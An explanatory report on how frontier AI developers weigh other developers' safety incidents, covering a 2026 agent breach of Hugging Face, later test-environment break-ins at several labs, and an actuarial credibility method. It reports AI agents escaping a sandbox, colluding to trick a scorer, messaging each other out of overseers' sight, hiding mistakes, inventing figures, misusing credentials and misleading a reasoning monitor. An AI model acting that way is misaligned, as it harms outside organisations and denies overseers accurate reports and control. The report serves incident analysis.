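# How frontier AI developers weigh safety incidents at other developers when judging their own risk

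## Peer incidents and a developer's estimate of its own risk

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lawmakers tend to define the term by computing power. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would come under its duties on systemic risk.

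When one frontier AI developer has a safety failure, the others have to decide how far it should change their view of their own exposure, which is how likely they are to suffer a given kind of incident and how much harm it would do. In July 2026, for instance, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For Anthropic or Google this was a peer incident, meaning a safety failure or a case of misuse at another developer, or at an organisation testing another developer's model. A peer incident can change a developer's estimate of likelihood or harm without changing the other. A security team that reads about a break-in elsewhere may think a break-in at its own company is no more likely than before, but realise that one would do far more harm than it had assumed.

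Some peer incidents are near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes one from 18 July 2026, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police, so the event counts as a near miss because no detective spent time on it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues for collecting such events because they carry information about the health of the whole system around a model. But calling something a near miss requires a guess about what might have happened, and two companies can guess differently about the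 same event.

The legal category is much narrower. The California Legislature counts the theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The term also covers catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and causes no catastrophe counts only if the model also deceived its developer in this way. Most events that developers might learn from are therefore peer incidents but not critical safety incidents.

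### Misuse, unauthorised action and theft

Misuse by users is the most familiar kind of exposure, such as when a criminal uses a model to break into a company's network faster than he could alone. In a threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cases of this kind from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to estimate the "uplift" in each, meaning how much more harm the attacker did with AI than he would have done without it.

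Unauthorised action is different because the model itself does something that nobody asked for or allowed, as Claude did when it sent the tip to the Philadelphia site.

Theft here means stealing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. An intruder who copies them from a developer's servers can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards.

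It matters which of these a peer incident involves, because the causes differ. If thieves get into one developer's servers with a stolen password, other developers have a reason to check their own passwords, but hardly any reason to think their models less obedient. Misuse can spread from one developer to another, because a hacker whom one company bans may simply open an account with the next. Unauthorised action depends more on how a company trains its models and what it lets them access during testing. These categories can overlap. One danger Anthropic analyses is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, which would be both a theft and an unauthorised action.

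### Where a developer states its own risk

Developers set out their view of their own risk in three sorts of document, which go by different names at different companies.

A safety framework sets out in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company must have in place before it goes further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability that could bring new risks of severe harm, starting with biology and chemistry. In September 2026, OpenAI applied one of its thresholds to a real model, announcing in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI reached that judgement after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations.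 OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code.

California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law lists ten topics that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the handling of critical safety incidents. None mentions incidents at other developers. However, one topic is the criteria that trigger an update to the framework, and a company could include a peer incident among them.

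A developer publishes a system card with a particular model to describe how it tested that model. The California law requires a "transparency report" with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as one. The largest developers must use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

Risk reports are newer than system cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's safety framework), and Anthropic expected to publish another every three to six months. Unlike a system card, it covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only staff use, and assesses the safeguards together with the models. Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage by its own models was "very low but not negligible", as was the risk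 that someone would use them to produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty about the latter.

The evidence behind such ratings comes mostly from inside the company. For sabotage, Anthropic drew on its experience with earlier models, what its training rewards, pre-release tests of the model's behaviour, and whether the model could undermine those tests. It then considered its internal monitoring and security. This argument has no obvious place for a failure at another developer, although such a failure could affect several of its steps. For example, if another developer's model had fooled the same kind of behavioural test, Anthropic would have a reason to trust its own test less.

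Anthropic also distinguishes two measures of risk, and a peer incident can move its estimates of them in opposite directions. Marginal risk is the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If a competitor turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, Anthropic's marginal risk may look smaller because the background risk is higher. But if Anthropic uses similar methods, the same news is a reason to raise its estimate of absolute risk.

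These documents are mostly written by employees of the company being assessed. For Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, the names are public. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) set out the main argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, two other people wrote an internal review, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an external one. Anthropic (2025) cut some passages from the public version but let its internal reviewers and METR read them.

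In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 risk rating of "very low" for automated research. A developer's published estimate is a reasoned opinion by people with a stake in the answer, and well-informed outsiders sometimes find the reasoning inadequate. Any claim that a peer incident "distorted" the estimate therefore has to account for the possibility that the estimate may already have been wrong.

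### Why other developers' incidents are tempting evidence

A developer that wants to know how often something goes badly wrong would ideally count its own cases, but it usually has almost none. Frontier models are recent, companies replace them every few months, and the worst outcomes are rare.

A small calculation shows how little a clean record proves. Imagine two developers, one whose true rate of serious incidents is one every five years and one whose rate is one every twenty, with incidents striking independently. The first has about a 67% chance of getting through two years without any. The second has about a 90% chance. After two quiet years, neither company could tell from its own history which of the two it was, even though one is four times as exposed as the other. Now take ten developers over the same two years. At the higher rate they would expect about four incidents between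 them, and at the lower rate about one, which is a difference that people might notice. (This only works if the ten are alike in the relevant way, and that is where most of the difficulty lies.)

Peer incidents are also useful because a company's own record may look clean only because nobody has checked it properly. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, made this criticism in a letter to Anthropic about incidents during the company's own tests. By Anthropic's account, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter is political, but the dates suggest that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, which found incidents already recorded in Anthropic's files. Before July, a risk estimate based only on Anthropic's known incidents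 would have been too low.

This is an argument for examining incidents at other developers, but it doesn't settle how much a developer should then change its estimate of its own risk. Anthropic's best evidence came from its own transcripts, which it reviewed because of OpenAI's disclosure.

### Overweighting and underweighting

Overweighting a peer incident means changing one's own risk estimate by more than the evidence from the incident supports, and underweighting means changing it by less. Suppose a developer puts its chance of a certain kind of incident in the coming year at 5%, hears of one at a competitor, and raises its estimate to 20%. If the evidence justified 30%, the developer has underweighted the incident, and if it justified 8%, the developer has overweighted it. Telling which requires a standard for how much the incident should count, which depends among other things on how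 similar the two companies are and what the developer already knew. A developer that doesn't change its estimate may be right if it had expected such an incident and already allowed for it.

A company's later safety record is also weak evidence of whether it judged a competitor's accident correctly. A company that dismisses the accident and then has no accident of its own for a year may have judged well or been lucky, and because accidents are so rare, one year is seldom enough to tell which.

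A developer's estimate of its risk is also easy to confuse with its reaction. A developer might raise the chance of a disaster from 1% to 2% and halt some of its testing for a week. This is a sensible response to a modest change in the estimate if the disaster would be terrible and a week's delay does little harm. A dramatic response is therefore compatible with a sober estimate, though critics naturally point to pauses, new rules and emergency reviews because they are visible from outside. Conversely, a company may privately be quite alarmed and do nothing because acting would mean giving up a product launch.

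The published record makes the influence of peer incidents even harder to measure. Developers rate risk in words, and "very low" might cover a wide range of probabilities. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but without numbers an outsider cannot work out how large that change was. Companies also give more than one reason for what they change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), when OpenAI tightened its safety measures in August 2026, it insisted that this was not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach and that stronger models called for higher standards anyway. That may well be true, but it means that nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the change to attribute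 to the breach, which was OpenAI's own incident rather than a peer's.

### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured whether frontier developers overweight or underweight incidents at other developers. Several come near the question.

The closest study of how developers rank risks is *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 35 developers at IBM building products around AI agents. Each participant ranked five risks relevant to their own product and explained the order. Fourteen talked about how well the agent did its task, 13 about whether users would adopt it, 12 about failures in production, 11 about regulation and nine about business objectives. Accidents at other companies are not among the main considerations the paper reports. This may hint that developers underweight such accidents, but it is weak evidence, since the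 interviewers did not ask about them and IBM's product teams are very different from the people who write risk reports at Anthropic or OpenAI. Another finding may apply better to frontier developers. Nine of the 35 described a field so new that they had little guidance and relied on their own judgement and experience with older systems. People in that position might give a lot of weight to a vivid incident at another company, or might never hear of it.

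In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) asked when an incident in one place is informative about another. They built a tool that compares a new AI product with 2,034 recorded incidents and ranks the most relevant ones. The product and the incident can be quite different. For a digital wallet, the tool picked out a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. To test the tool, 21 graduate students and researchers drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, then revised it after using the tool. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities the researchers asked about, but there was no control group, so the improvement might have come from spending more time on the plan. A more important limitation is that the tool learned what counts as relevant from ratings by an AI model, GPT-4o. An incident can be highly relevant in that sense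 and still justify only a tiny change in a probability, and the study did not ask anyone to estimate one.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers report for their models with harms recorded in the news. Bias and toxic content made up over 44% of the risks that developers named and 27% of the recorded harms. For risks tied to the models' capabilities, the figures were 37% and 24%. These gaps don't establish that developers worry too much about either category, because a risk's share of a list is not an estimate of its likelihood. The news is also a poor measure of actual harm, since journalists also choose what stands out.

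Two other surveys are less directly relevant. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) combines 16 interviews, 86 survey responses and 874 recorded incidents, and concerns programmers who build on models that others have trained. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 experts, including people at the leading laboratories, but asked which safety practices they supported.

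A direct test of whether developers overweight or underweight peer incidents would need a developer's numerical estimate of its own risk from before an incident, another from after it, and a defensible figure for how much the estimate should have changed. No developer has published such a pair of estimates. Evidence for either view therefore has to come from developers' public statements and actions, and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies have watched one another's accidents for much longer.

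## What developers did after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The fullest record of frontier developers reacting to an incident at another developer begins in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Over the next three months, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI disclosed more cases in which their models had accessed real systems without permission. Many of these happened before the Hugging Face breach, including one in January.

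### OpenAI's disclosure

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported an intruder in its systems, which it suspected was an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and relied on a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to contain them. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them pass the test.

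That was enough for another developer to act on, but it left a lot unexplained. By 24 July, people across the industry were pressing OpenAI for a fuller account, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The company promised a technical report but gave no date.

The report came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, gives a chronology that starts two months before the breach. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a piece of shared software, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a first security incident in early July didn't know about the agents' message board or understand how much it mattered. They rebuilt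 the shared software and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and its staff connected the two events the next day. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in its systems more than seven weeks before it understood what was happening. In the technical report, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it wrote "should have". OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring, which checks the reasoning models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company already had this kind of monitoring in July but had not applied it to these tests.

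OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate part of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand transcripts, which are logs of what a model wrote and did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. These agents worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

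OpenAI asked the three investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the early signs during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, and the company's handling of the incident. OpenAI didn't pay for the work, but it could remove non-public information from the text. Other developers therefore have only OpenAI's account of how the activity went unrecognised for so long.

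### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and before either report came out. It cited the disclosure as its reason in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its staff wanted to know whether Claude had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. They examined 141,006 evaluation runs (single attempts by a model at a test task) in which this could have happened. On the first day they found suspicious transcripts and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the end of the second day they had identified three incidents.

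All three happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, where a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret information. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, provided the environment. Anthropic incorrectly told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access.

In the case Anthropic considered most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. The earliest of these events happened in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing its account of the events, and neither had noticed anything.

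The three incidents took up only six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. If the company had instead closely read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts, it would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. With 10,000 transcripts, the chance would still have been only about 36%. OpenAI's disclosure helped by giving Anthropic something specific to look for, because signs of internet access are much easier to search for than signs of an unspecified problem.

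Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose quickly, and that the agent had missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR's upcoming independent investigation of the incidents. It contained a fourth incident, the oldest of the four, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

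Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, including transcripts from training runs and from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for traces of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

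It is fairly reassuring that the scan caught all four known cases, but four is a small number to test a search on, and Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. The company also found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. The scan did catch that incident, but other transcripts might mislead a reviewing model in the same way. Anthropic's statement about cases of "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out milder ones, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which the company disclosed in October.

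Further study also changed Anthropic's view of the first three incidents. In July it had mostly blamed how the tests were set up. By September it also blamed the models, which had too readily explained away evidence that their targets were real.

### The fault at Irregular

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Anthropic says neither company knew the test machines were connected to the internet until Anthropic's review.

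Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the internet during its tests as well. This was separate from the Hugging Face breach, although both involved OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests and became public within two weeks of each other. The breach began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, and its models had to break out of a sandbox. In the Irregular case, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August, the internet connection was already open. A fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into that website. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) pointed out that Claude Opus 4.7 had done something very similar.

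OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic's review, which exposed a fault at Irregular. By 29 July, Irregular was telling OpenAI about a second failure that OpenAI hadn't known about. The dates and Anthropic's account both suggest that OpenAI's disclosure led to this discovery, though Irregular may have found the OpenAI case some other way in those two days.

Meta was the third developer affected. According to an Associated Press timeline, it disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had reached the internet during tests by Irregular and hacked another company. Irregular said the cause was the test-environment problem Anthropic had described the week before.

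Google was the last developer to disclose, more than six weeks later. On 18 September it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, again in tests run by Irregular. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model had guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two, and that it stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Google confirmed this only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, which would mean Google had known for about seven weeks.

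Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular also confirmed that the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google came from the same issue. For OpenAI, this can only mean the case disclosed on 4 August. Constantin dates the incidents to May, which can't be right for all of them, because Anthropic's first three go back to April and its fourth to January. Anthropic traces all four to a misconfiguration in tests built by the same partner, so either the fault lasted for about half a year or Irregular had more than one fault of the same kind.

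The companies have described the fault differently. OpenAI and Meta called it a misconfiguration, while Anthropic also cited a misunderstanding with its partner. A source told Axios that the test environment had internet access on purpose, to make the tests realistic, and that Irregular and the developers hadn't fully agreed on procedures. Yet Irregular told *The Wall Street Journal* that Gemini should not have been able to get online. Perhaps only some people at these companies expected a live connection. That would explain why Anthropic told Claude it was offline when it wasn't, but nobody has published enough to confirm this.

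Whatever its exact nature, the fault was a common cause, meaning one fault that produces incidents at several developers. Constantin argues that outsiders should therefore judge the events differently. Four companies independently losing control of four models would be alarming evidence about the models, but one badly configured environment is better evidence of how developers manage their suppliers. This argument holds for how the models got online, but less well for what they did there. A supplier's mistake doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real target, while Anthropic's research model and Google's Gemini stopped when they recognised one.

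### Tests in Britain four days after the disclosure

Another outside tester besides Irregular had trouble that month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, started a round of cybersecurity tests on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic did not announce that it had stopped until 30 July.

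AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. The institute ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

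In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and disclosed the incident publicly the next day. It has found no resulting harm.

AISI did not say in its report that OpenAI's disclosure had affected how it set up these tests. It wrote that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It mentioned the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only near the end, as signs that the risks were shifting.

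AISI's staff may have planned the tests before 21 July and seen no reason to change them. They may have considered the Hugging Face breach and decided that it had little to do with them, since OpenAI's models had broken out of a sandbox and AISI's models would have internet access anyway. Or they may not have thought about it at all. The second line of reasoning is weak because OpenAI had just reported that its models, once online, attacked an outside company to pass a test. That is more worrying for a tester who gives models internet access from the start, because the models don't have to escape first. This is easier to see in hindsight, but of all the events that summer, it is the most likely example of an organisation giving too little weight to a peer's safety incident.

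The British tests also show how much test conditions matter. Since GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, Mythos 5 must have misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs involved a break-in. The two figures measure different things, because AISI counted attempts as well as successes and gave every model a live connection, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules.

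In several of these cases, the model had a task it couldn't complete. When OpenAI reviewed its test, it found that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and its research model targeted real companies when they couldn't reach the fictional ones. AISI cautioned that impossible tasks are only part of the explanation, because in some of its runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and misbehaved anyway.

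Anthropic published its own review of the British case on 23 October. It reported that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from the attack once it had begun, even when the company told the model that it was dealing with real people. AISI published a study of the same behaviour that day.

### OpenAI's wider review

OpenAI, meanwhile, was reviewing its own records. In an update on 28 July, it said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach, but had found a small number of cases in which models used login details that other people had accidentally left exposed online. Four accounts were connected with the breach and a few more with other tests.

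The list grew over the next two months, and much of it came from outsiders. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

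On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid their mistakes, looked for login details they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to public websites. In one case, models used internal software to pass each other answers during training, much as the agents behind the Hugging Face breach had done. One model invented earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company's security controls had been inadequate and that its models had improved faster than it expected.

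The next incidents to be disclosed involved governments. On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a public portal for health statistics on 18 June, and complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. A day later OpenAI reported that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of several American government agencies, though it found no sign of a break-in. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. On 28 September Transluce described failed attempts to hack Canada's national archives in May and June, but it could not confidently link them to OpenAI.

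None of this contradicts what OpenAI wrote in July, since nothing in the later disclosures is as serious as the breach. But in late July other developers had one extraordinary event to consider, which OpenAI called "unprecedented", and by the end of September they could also see a string of smaller incidents going back almost a year, some of which resembled parts of the breach. A developer that reached its conclusions in July and never revisited them would have been relying on outdated information.

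### How long the failures went unnoticed

The table gives the main cases in which models attacked real systems during tests.

| Developer or tester | Date of event | Date found | What prompted the search | Date disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face breach) | July 2026, with early signs from May | 19–20 July | OpenAI's security alert | 21 July |
| Anthropic (three incidents) | From April 2026 | 24 July | OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
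| Anthropic (fourth incident) | January 2026 | August | Gathering transcripts for METR | September |
| OpenAI (Irregular's tests) | May 2026, according to Constantin | 29 July | Notice from Irregular | 4 August |
| UK AISI (Anthropic and OpenAI models) | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | AISI's security alert | 4 August |
| Meta | May 2026, according to Constantin | Late July, according to Irregular | Notice from Irregular | 5 August |
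| Google | May 2026 | Late July, according to Irregular | Notice from Irregular | 18 September, after press questions |

Anthropic's first three incidents are the strongest evidence that a peer incident can lead a developer to discover its own failures, because Anthropic itself credited OpenAI's disclosure. Some of the activity in those incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it only because METR had become involved after the first three. The evidence is less direct for the failures at Meta and Google and for OpenAI's second failure, because it depends on Irregular having learned of the fault from Anthropic. AISI's own monitoring caught the British case, so it isn't part of this chain.

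Someone might have found Anthropic's incidents anyway. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported that Irregular was conducting its own investigation by 30 July, though Anthropic had already alerted it. Discovery before the review seems unlikely. The public software library where Mythos 5 published its malicious code removed the code automatically, but this apparently led nobody to Anthropic. One of the systems that ran the code belonged to a security company whose business includes scanning for malware.

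OpenAI's models had broken out of a sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in a particular piece of software, while Claude had used connections that nobody had closed. If Anthropic had checked only for that flaw, it would have missed all four incidents.

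## How much another developer's incident should count

Insurers face a similar problem when they set premiums. A driver with no accidents in three years may be careful or just lucky, so the insurer combines his record with those of similar drivers. Actuaries call this method credibility theory, and the share of the estimate based on the driver's own record is called the credibility weight. Frontier developers could treat safety incidents the same way, counting evaluation runs where an insurer counts years of driving. They could then calculate how far a peer's incident should move their own risk estimate and check whether they are giving it too much or too little weight.

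### Pooling the records of several developers

Each developer has its own incident rate, which nobody knows exactly, and these rates vary around a group average. Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007) described banks this way in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data and Expert Opinions*. Before a bank has any records, its best estimate of its rate comes from industry data. As its records accumulate, the estimate moves towards the bank's own experience.

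The usual mathematics for this is the gamma-Poisson model. The Poisson part deals with luck. A developer whose true rate is one incident per 100,000 runs still has a 37% chance of getting through 100,000 runs without any, and a 26% chance of having two or more. The gamma part deals with differences between developers. It is a curve with two settings, a and b, that describes how the true rates are spread across the group. The average rate is a divided by b, and for any given average, larger settings mean that the developers are more alike. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an actuarial textbook, gives the resulting estimate for one member of the group. With runs counted in units of 100,000, it is:

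(a + own incidents) / (b + own runs)

It is as if the developer had already watched b units of activity and seen a incidents before it began counting its own.

A formula named after the actuary Hans Bühlmann makes the balance between a developer's own rate and the group average easier to see. The estimate is Z times the developer's own rate plus (1 − Z) times the group average. The credibility weight Z is n / (n + k), where n is the amount of the developer's own experience. The number k is how much one developer's count varies by chance, divided by how much the true rates differ between developers. In the gamma-Poisson model, k equals b, and both formulas give the same answer.

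In a hypothetical case, a developer has had no incidents in 100,000 runs, while its peers average one per 100,000. How many incidents should it expect in its next 100,000 runs?

| How alike the developers are | a and b | Weight on own record (Z) | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Infinitely large | 0 | 1 | 63% |
| Fairly alike | 2 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 44% |
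| Very unlike | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.33 | 23% |

The same facts support estimates that differ by a factor of three. If one risk analyst takes other developers' records very seriously and another mostly ignores them, they may disagree about how alike the companies are, without either being biased.

The developer's own record matters more as it grows. After a million clean runs, the estimate would be 0.17 if the developers are fairly similar and 0.05 if they are very different. If they were identical, the estimate would stay at 1, but the chance of a million clean runs would then be less than one in 20,000, so a developer with that record should no longer believe it is identical to the others.

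Suppose the group average came from five peers, each with 100,000 runs, who had five incidents between them. If one of the peers then has another incident, the average rises from 1 to 1.2 per 100,000 runs. With k held at 2, the developer's estimate rises from 0.67 to 0.80. The developer would overweight the news if it doubled its estimate and underweight it if it made no change. For developers that are very different from each other, the right change is smaller, from 0.33 to 0.40.

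### Where the weight comes from

All of this depends on the value of k. According to OpenActTexts, actuaries sometimes choose it by judgement, balancing how quickly the estimate responds to new experience against how stable it is. They can also calculate it by checking whether the counts in a group vary more than chance would explain.

With only a few companies this calculation is very fragile. Say the five peers had 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 incidents. That is slightly more uneven than luck would usually produce, and the standard calculation gives k = 2, the "fairly alike" row of the table. Move one incident, so that the counts are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4, and k drops to 0.5, the "very unlike" row. Move one the other way, to 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the differences are no larger than luck would produce, so the calculation treats the developers as identical. The total is five incidents every time. (The calculation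 also takes the group average as known, which is generous with five companies.)

It also matters which peer has the sixth incident. If the counts are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 and the next incident happens at the company that already had three, the average rises, but so does the evidence that this company is unusual. If the developer then recalculates k, its estimate for itself falls from 0.67 to 0.53. If the incident instead happens at a company with a clean record, the estimate rises to 1.2. Five companies are too few to take these numbers literally, but the direction makes sense. A failure at a company that had seemed safe is stronger evidence of risk at similar companies than another failure at an accident-prone company, which is mostly evidence about that company.

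Banks had the same difficulty, and Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006) proposed a way to handle it in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*. Experts set the starting estimate and say how sure they are of it, and the estimate then depends more on the data as they accumulate. The experts can also revise the estimate when something changes, such as a new control. AI developers would need to do this often, because the simple formula only works if a company's true incident rate stays the same while it counts incidents, and frontier developers replace their models every few months.

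*Variations from Gamma-Poisson*, an actuarial paper, compares alternatives to the gamma-Poisson model and finds that models with nearly the same predictions for a whole group can imply substantially different weights for a member's own record. A model can therefore fit the industry's total number of incidents well and still give a developer's own record the wrong weight.

### Incidents with a common cause

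The formula treats incidents as independent evidence, but often they aren't independent. In Anthropic's July review, six of 141,006 runs involved a break-in. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed the disclosure, pointed out that four of the six runs involved the same organisation and that all six took place in one supplier's test environment. The count could therefore be six runs, three incidents or one fault, which gives a rate per 100,000 runs of 4.3, 2.1 or 0.7. The lowest count is sensible for estimating how often test environments fail, but too low for estimating how often a model misbehaves once it is online, because the model had a new chance to stop in each run.

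When one fault causes incidents at several companies, as Irregular confirmed had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, other developers should count it once. Suppose four peers each report one incident in 100,000 runs, all because of the same supplier. A developer that uses a different supplier has learned of one fault in 400,000 runs. If it has had no incidents in 100,000 runs of its own and the companies are fairly alike, it should estimate its rate at 0.17 incidents per 100,000 runs. Counting the four reports as independent would give 0.67, about four times as high.

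The reports are much more alarming for a developer that uses the same supplier. It needs to estimate the chance that its own test environment has the fault, rather than use the group average. The textbook's formula for yes-or-no questions is (a + x) / (a + b + m), where x is the number of customers with the fault and m is the number checked. If a and b are both 1, which assumes no prior knowledge of how common the fault is, four faulty customers out of four give an 83% chance that the next one has it. If six more customers had checked and found nothing, the chance would be 42%. Either figure is high enough to justify checking the same day.

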